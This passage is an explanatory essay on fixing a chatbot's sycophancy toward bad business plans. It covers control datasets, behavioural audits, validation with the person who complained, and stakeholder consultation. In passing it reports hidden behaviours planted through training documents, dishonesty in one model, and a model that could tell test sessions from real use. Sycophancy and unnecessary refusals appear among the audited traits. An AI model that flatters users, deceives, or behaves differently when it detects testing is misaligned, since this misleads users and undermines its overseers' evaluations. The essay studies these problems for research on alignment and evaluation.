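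The developer can also test the correction before training by giving it to the chatbot as an instruction. When Hahm and colleagues merely told the model trained on the Ducky documents to explain science like a rubber duck, it discouraged friendships in 45% of responses. Without the documents, the same instructions never had this effect. The developer could likewise tell the chatbot to be frank about business plans and then ask it about other things, such as a friend's wedding speech. This has worked only for links the researchers created themselves, and they already knew which behavior to look for.

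### Finding the cause after training

If the chatbot changes in an unexpected way, the developer needs to know whether the correction or something else about the data caused the change. To help find out, the developer can make a *matched control*, a second dataset with the same prompts, generator and number of pairs, but without the correction. For the business-plan data, the generator could rewrite each flattering reply without making it franker, and the developer would mark the rewrite as chosen. Lowet and Kurzeja's handbook on careful work served a similar purpose.

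Suppose the original chatbot drops a correct answer 5% of the time when a user objects, and the corrected one does so 15% of the time. If the control model also reaches 15%, the generator's habits probably caused the increase, and a different generator might fix the problem. If the control model stays at 5%, the frank replies are the more likely cause.

Matched controls have worked well for this kind of diagnosis. Hahm and colleagues used them to show that neither the Ducky documents nor the fine-tuning was enough alone, and Google used a comparable run to link the missing mentions to the penalty. But differences between models can be due to chance. With 1,000 responses from each model, the difference between rates of 12% and 15% is only about two standard errors. A developer who compares 40 behaviors at the usual 5% threshold should expect about two false alarms even if nothing has changed.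 Training both models more than once is also worthwhile, because some side effects don't recur.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* offers a more direct approach for reinforcement learning, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It appeared only in December 2026, so there has been little time to apply it to side effects like these.

A control can't reveal a change that nobody measures, so developers also need broad tests. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic used about 1,300 scenario descriptions. Two investigator models each worked through them, playing users and simulating tools, and a judge scored Opus 4.8 on several dozen kinds of behavior. One was sycophancy, which Anthropic defines as "excessive praise or validation of bad ideas". That is close to what the adviser complained about. Others included warmth, unnecessary refusals and failing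 to mention important facts. Developers elsewhere can run a smaller version with Petri, an open-source package.

These tests can detect differences between models across many situations. It is less clear whether they would have caught the problem in Opus 4.7, because Anthropic doesn't explain how it discovered the dishonesty. Opus 4.8 could also easily tell simulated sessions from real ones, so its behavior in the tests may not fully match its behavior with users. Some habits are also too odd for anyone to think of listing. For example, people who tried Opus 4.8 before its release reported that it sometimes told them to go to bed.

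Once a developer has found the cause, removing the data responsible can work. The best real-world evidence is Opus 4.7, although there was no controlled comparison, and removing the data took away some of Opus 4.8's business ability. Removing only the worst examples is less dependable, and it didn't reduce the sycophancy Blank and colleagues studied. Hahm and colleagues also prevented a hidden behavior from emerging by training the model to unlearn it, but that requires knowing what the behavior is.

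Removing all the business-plan data would bring the flattery back. If the control model has the same side effect, the developer can keep the prompts and have another model write the replies. If only the corrected model has it, the developer could add examples of the old behavior in the area that changed, as C3PO does for prompts outside a correction's scope. Nobody in these studies tested this fix on a side effect, so the developer would have to repeat the broad tests afterward.

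## Checking examples and results with the people who wanted the change

A chatbot can pass every test for side effects and still not do what the adviser wanted. Software engineers distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a product meets its written requirements, from *validation*, which checks whether it's what people wanted. For the business-plan complaint, a judge can do much of the verification by scoring replies against the description, but validation requires asking the adviser, and perhaps some of the adviser's clients.

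### Tests that share the misreading

Suppose a developer reads the complaint as a ban on praising plans that lose money. One model writes the training pairs from that reading, and another writes a test with 100 plans, half of which lose money. The trained chatbot criticizes those 50, praises the other 50 and scores 100%. Then the adviser looks at the profitable plans and finds 20 that no bank would lend against. The chatbot praised those 20 plans, so it should have scored 80%.

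In *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024), nine people who build software with language models used a tool called EvalGen to create automatic tests for a program that listed the well-known people and organizations in tweets. All nine wanted a rule against hashtags. One meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", the program shouldn't list Nike. Another wanted it to list Nike, but without the "#". Both got the same test, which looked for "#" in the output, so a list containing "Nike" passed even for the person who wanted Nike left out.

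EvalGen was supposed to prevent this by writing several candidate tests and choosing the one that best matched the user's grades. But every candidate came from GPT-4's interpretation of the rule, so grading could not produce a test that fitted the first person's interpretation.

A judge's verdict may also depend surprisingly little on the description. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the responses in 1,000 health conversations the same and reversed the criterion for judging them, which should have reversed the verdict. The verdict reversed for only 16.8% of the responses from one model and 32.2% of those from another. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been poor, although the researchers checked them by hand. A developer can run the same test by reversing the complaint. If the judge approves a reply both for flattering the user and for not flattering the user,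 its scores aren't evidence about flattery.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that when models evaluate other models' evaluations, the results can become consistent with each other while drifting away from human judgment.

### Reviews, prototypes and acceptance tests

Requirements engineers' validation methods include reviews, prototypes, and acceptance tests. In a review, people read the requirements to look for faults. A prototype is a rough version that the customer can try before programmers build the real one. An acceptance test is a set of cases that the product must handle to the customer's satisfaction before the customer accepts it. For training data, a few contrasting replies can serve as the prototype, and prompts that the developer sets aside before training as the acceptance test.

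Reviewing the written requirements can't recover what the customer said but nobody wrote down. In *Interview Review*, Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues therefore reviewed the earlier interview in which a customer explains what they want. They had 42 students play analysts and customers in recorded interviews about phone apps. Afterward, each analyst listened to their own interview, and each customer listened to one from another pair. Whenever they heard something ambiguous, they stopped the recording and wrote down the question they would have asked.

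| Who noticed the ambiguity | Share of all ambiguities |
| --- | --- |
| The analyst, during the interview | 30% |
| The analyst during the interview, and the outside reviewer | 2% |
| The analyst, only on listening again | 26% |
| The outside reviewer only | 37% |
| Both, on listening again | 5% |

The two listeners found 68% of the ambiguities only from the recordings, and they rarely noticed the same ones. Listening again took about twice as long as the interview, judging by incomplete records.

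The study counted ambiguities but did not test whether the new questions would have brought out anything useful. Students told to look for ambiguity may also have found plenty that would never cause trouble. But a conversation with the adviser might last half an hour, so it would take little effort for the developer and a colleague to listen to it again separately and compare their questions.

### Showing cases before generating thousands

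People who label data professionally already do a small trial first. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes a pilot phase in which several people label the same documents, measure how often they agree, and revise the guidelines before labeling the rest. The same approach can work when the labeler is a model. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) reports that revising the guidelines raised a model's score for matching people's labels from 0.36 to 0.58, where 1 is a perfect match.

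Examples are useful because people describe their own preferences badly. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, asked people which email addresses a website should accept. One participant wrote that an address "should finish with .com or co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". A developer who implemented the written rule would have blocked university addresses with that ending.

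In that study, GPT-4 spent five minutes asking each person about their preferences. Depending on the group, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or invented cases for the person to decide. GPT-4 then used the conversation to predict the person's decisions on new cases. Other participants wrote a paragraph about what they wanted, and GPT-4 used that to predict their decisions. The study had 388 participants and covered email addresses, reading recommendations, and when it's acceptable to steal a loaf of bread.

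GPT-4 usually made better predictions after questioning participants than after reading a paragraph they had written. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the paragraph in all three areas, though the result for stealing bread could be due to chance. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, although that could also be due to chance. Participants found being questioned no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one can probably ask better questions.

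For the business-plan complaint, the developer learns most from asking the adviser about cases near the boundary. Praise for the six-dog plan is unwanted under any reading of the complaint, so the developer learns almost nothing from the adviser's verdict on it. Praise for a seventeen-dog plan is unwanted under some readings but not others, so that verdict helps the developer work out which reading the adviser meant.

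### Criteria that change during grading

Seeing cases can also change what people want. Shankar's team called this *criteria drift*. As one participant in their study said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." While grading outputs, five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria for faults they hadn't foreseen and also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of the five at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept lists that were mostly proper nouns.

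People need criteria to grade outputs, but they can't work out those criteria without grading some. One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

But drift doesn't always improve the criteria. The people who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have discovered what they wanted, or they may just have got used to what the program did. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) examined this more closely in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asking ten experts (dietitians and math teachers) and ten ordinary users to write criteria for a chatbot's answers, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three answers.

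The criteria drifted here too, sometimes for good reasons. After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet, a dietitian added a criterion to exclude it. But both groups also started asking for things the answers happened to contain, such as bulleted lists. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that people may have been overfitting to the examples they saw. To guard against this, before showing the adviser any replies, a developer can ask what a good one would do.

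People also judge the same thing differently on different days. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate research ideas on a scale from 0 to 10 and do it again later, typically after about three weeks. One idea was the same both times. From the spread of its ratings, they estimated a measurement error of 1.585 points, so the smallest change that clearly exceeds the noise in one person's ratings is

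$$1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 1.585 \approx 4.4$$

A researcher who gave the idea a 4 in the first round and an 8 in the second might not have changed their mind. The relative importance that researchers gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did hold steady.

Zhang and colleagues also tuned a system to the first round of ratings and used it to pick ideas for the second. Its apparent improvement vanished when they corrected for the change in the ratings of the repeated idea. That correction is uncertain, because the average change was only 0.44 points and could be due to chance. The evidence that individual ratings are noisy is stronger, and it is a good reason not to ask the adviser to score replies out of ten. If the adviser instead chooses between two replies side by side, a strict mood affects both equally.

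The replies should also be about the same length. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators gave credit for long answers with many references even when the references were of doubtful quality.

In *iRULER* (2026), six people wrote their own grading criteria, applied them to sample texts and revised them until they were satisfied, which took an average of 1.9 rounds. One participant said that using the criteria immediately exposed their flaws, but found it exhausting to judge the criteria and the text at once. It may therefore be kinder to let the adviser judge the replies and leave rewriting the criteria to the developer.

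### Turning twenty choices into rules

The adviser's choices can be used to write general rules as well as to correct individual pairs. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) presents a method that turns a short instruction and about 20 preference pairs into a written spec. A language model reads the pairs and proposes rules that would explain the choices. The system merges similar rules, tests them on other pairs and ranks them. A model then combines the best ones into a prompt of 150 to 300 words. The chatbot receives this prompt with every query, and the chatbot's weights stay the same.

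Krishnan and colleagues compared the model with the spec to one trained with DPO on 1,000 pairs, using seven existing preference datasets. On average, a judge preferred the spec model's replies in 75% of comparisons. Its weakest result was 58%, on a dataset about general helpfulness. On that dataset, the spec model barely improved on the original model, winning 55% of comparisons, while the DPO model clearly improved on it, winning 70%. They conclude that the method works when a few rules can express the preferences. A complaint about flattering bad business plans looks like a good candidate.

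The 75% figure needs some caution because no people judged the replies, and the automated judge was right only 60% to 70% of the time when the researchers tested it on pairs with known answers from three of the datasets. They also tried only one DPO setup. So the result doesn't show that 20 choices can replace a training set.

The list of rules is more useful for validation because the adviser can read it. Suppose the adviser's choices produce the rule "Prefer replies that contain a dollar amount". The adviser can say that this was a coincidence, and the developer then knows the feature is spurious before training on it. People seem comfortable editing such lists. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), participants checked a system's scoring criteria against real examples and deleted criteria that were redundant or too specific. None of these studies tested whether people who read the rules notice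 when a complaint has been misread.

Results from Krishnan and colleagues complicate the advice to concentrate on close cases. In their main setup, using 20 random pairs gave a 70% win rate against DPO, while using 20 pairs whose two replies had similar quality scores gave 52%. When the spec was a plain numbered list, the order reversed, with 47% for random pairs and 58% for close ones. Two replies of similar quality aren't the same as a case near the boundary of a complaint, but the result is a reason to include some random pairs too, which the 50-pair audit already provides.

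### When people want different things

So far, only the adviser has had a say in the change. But a change should serve all its *stakeholders*, meaning the person who wrote the complaint, other users, and anyone else the chatbot's behavior affects. The adviser's clients might find the blunt reply humiliating, and people who never wanted a loan might resent having everything judged by a bank's standards.

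*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, is the best-known attempt to train a model on what a large group wants. A sample of 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and off-topic suggestions, which left 275 statements.

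To choose among these, they sorted the participants into groups with similar voting patterns and calculated each statement's *group-aware consensus*. For a statement $s$, this is the product of the estimated rates of agreement in all the groups:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

Suppose 95% of one group and 40% of a second group, half as large, agree with a statement. Overall, 77% of people agree, enough to win a majority vote. But the consensus score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, well below the researchers' eventual cutoff of about 0.72.

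They reworded the successful statements as training principles, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained one model on these principles and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and was about equally capable.

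That result is encouraging, but it is neither verification nor validation in the sense above. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted a year later that the question was still open. The people who compared the finished models came from a separate labeling platform, so the study doesn't show whether the participants got what they had voted for.

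He and colleagues argue that many of the public's principles are so vague that they would fail as laws. For example, "Choose the response that is most worthwhile" gives a model nothing definite to do. Some proposals also conflicted, such as one for AI to be accepting of all races, religions and sexual orientations and another for it not to be trained on the principles of DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion). Huang and colleagues left the model to trade off conflicting principles, and agree that this needs much more human input.

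The vagueness may come from seeking consensus. He et al. point out that legislators find it easier to pass an ambiguous law, because each can read their preferred meaning into it. The same probably applies to "most worthwhile". An adviser and a client could both vote for "be honest but kind about business plans" and then disagree about every reply to the dog-grooming van plan.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes another criticism, that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The consensus score is meant to prevent that, and it gives a large dissenting group something close to a veto. But the researchers' method found only two groups, so a minority that makes up 5% of one of them could unanimously reject a statement and hardly affect its score.

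For a narrow complaint, I expect votes on concrete replies to be more informative than votes on principles, but a developer can also ask experts and ordinary users different questions. Szymanski and colleagues found that experts focused on what information an answer should contain, while ordinary users cared more about whether they could understand it. The adviser could therefore decide which flaw the reply must mention, and clients could judge whether the reply is clear and bearable to read.

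If the people consulted still disagree, averaging their verdicts would hide the conflict. Suppose the adviser wants the chatbot to discourage the retired bookshop owner, but bookshop owners want it to leave them alone. The developer could narrow the correction to people who can't afford the loss, which might satisfy both. Otherwise, someone responsible for the chatbot has to decide, and should write down the decision and the reason.

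### A protocol for the business-plan complaint

The procedure below takes the adviser about an hour before training and another hour after it. Its parts come from research on interviews, software tests and prompts. None of these studies tested the whole procedure or tried it on preference pairs for training, so its use here is an inference.

The developer starts by preparing ten cases with two replies each and privately predicting which reply the adviser will prefer. Predicting first is my own addition, in effect, to the methods above: it turns a misreading into a visible mistake. Most of the cases lie near the boundary:

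| Case | Reply A | Reply B | What the choice settles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The van needs nineteen dogs a day and the plan has six | Starts with the shortfall | Starts with a compliment, then gives the shortfall | Whether a warm opening is harmless |
| The same van, with seventeen dogs | Advises against the lease | Suggests ways to find two more dogs | How serious a flaw has to be |
| A bakery that will clear $90 a month | Praises the profit | Warns that no bank would lend against it | Whether the bank is really the standard |
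| The office cleaner with four signed contracts | Praises the plan | Praises it and looks for risks | Whether replies to sound plans should change |
| "thinking of getting a dog grooming van, good idea??" | Asks for the costs | Lists costs to look into | How to treat a sketchy plan |
| The fifteen-year-old's lemonade stand | Points out the $12 loss | Says it sounds fun | Whether the correction covers children |
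| The retired owner's bookshop | Points out the yearly loss | Talks about the shop | Whether it covers losses people can afford |
| Someone quitting a job to write a novel | Comments on chapter one | Also asks about savings | Whether it covers more than business plans |
| A van owner who signed the lease yesterday | Explains why the van loses money | Goes straight to finding customers | What to do when the warning comes too late |
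| "My brother-in-law says the van will be fine" | Repeats the numbers | Asks what he bases that on | How to respond when the user objects |

For each case, the developer first asks, "What should a good reply do here?" This question comes before the replies because evidence shows that examples influence people's criteria. The developer then shows the two replies in random order and asks which one the adviser would want a client to get. The adviser can also answer "either" or "neither." The developer then asks, "What made the difference?" and "What would have to change about this person for you to choose the other one?" The last question is based on inference, but it should bring out conditions that the adviser hasn't thought to mention.

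With the adviser's permission, the developer records the conversation, and then the developer and a colleague listen to it separately. The student interviews support this step. Each answer has a different consequence for the data:

| The adviser's answer | What the developer does |
| --- | --- |
| The predicted reply | Keeps the reading |
| The other reply | Corrects the reading and rewrites every pair of that kind |
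| "Either is fine" | Uses the two replies as a tie |
| "Neither" | Works out a better reply with the adviser and shows it to the generator |
| "It depends on whether they can return the van" | Adds two versions of the case that differ only in that fact |

The developer should also put two or three of the cases into the judge's instructions. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), representative examples make automatic judges agree more with people, but too much complexity makes them agree less. Including all ten cases with every exception could therefore reduce the judge's agreement with people.

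Next, the generator writes about a hundred pairs, and the adviser judges ten random ones without seeing the labels. If several verdicts differ from the labels, the developer revises their interpretation and has the generator write another hundred. The *iRULER* participants needed about two rounds, but there were only six of them and they were writing grading criteria, so this is weak evidence for how many rounds an adviser will need. If all ten verdicts match, a widespread misreading is unlikely, but a rarer one could easily go unnoticed.

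Before training, the developer sets aside 30 new prompts as an acceptance test, 20 in scope and 10 near scope. Afterward, the adviser compares the old and new chatbots' replies without knowing which is which. If the training had made no difference, the adviser would prefer the new chatbot on 15 or more of the 20 in-scope prompts only about 2% of the time. On the near-scope prompts, the adviser should find the new replies no worse. The developer can also mix in two or three of the original cases to see whether the adviser still makes the same choices, since Zhang and colleagues' researchers often didn't give the same ratings twice.

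The developer can also use the adviser's verdicts to validate the judge. If the judge's verdicts match the adviser's, and change when the developer reverses the criterion, the judge can check thousands of replies that the adviser doesn't have time to read. Where their verdicts differ, the developer needs to find out why before relying on the judge's results for the larger set.

The adviser worried that a compliment makes clients forget the numbers. The developer could also test this without relying on the adviser's opinion, by giving some clients the warm reply about the van and others the blunt one, then asking them the next day what the biggest problem with the plan was. If both groups mention the nineteen dogs, the chatbot can use the warm reply.
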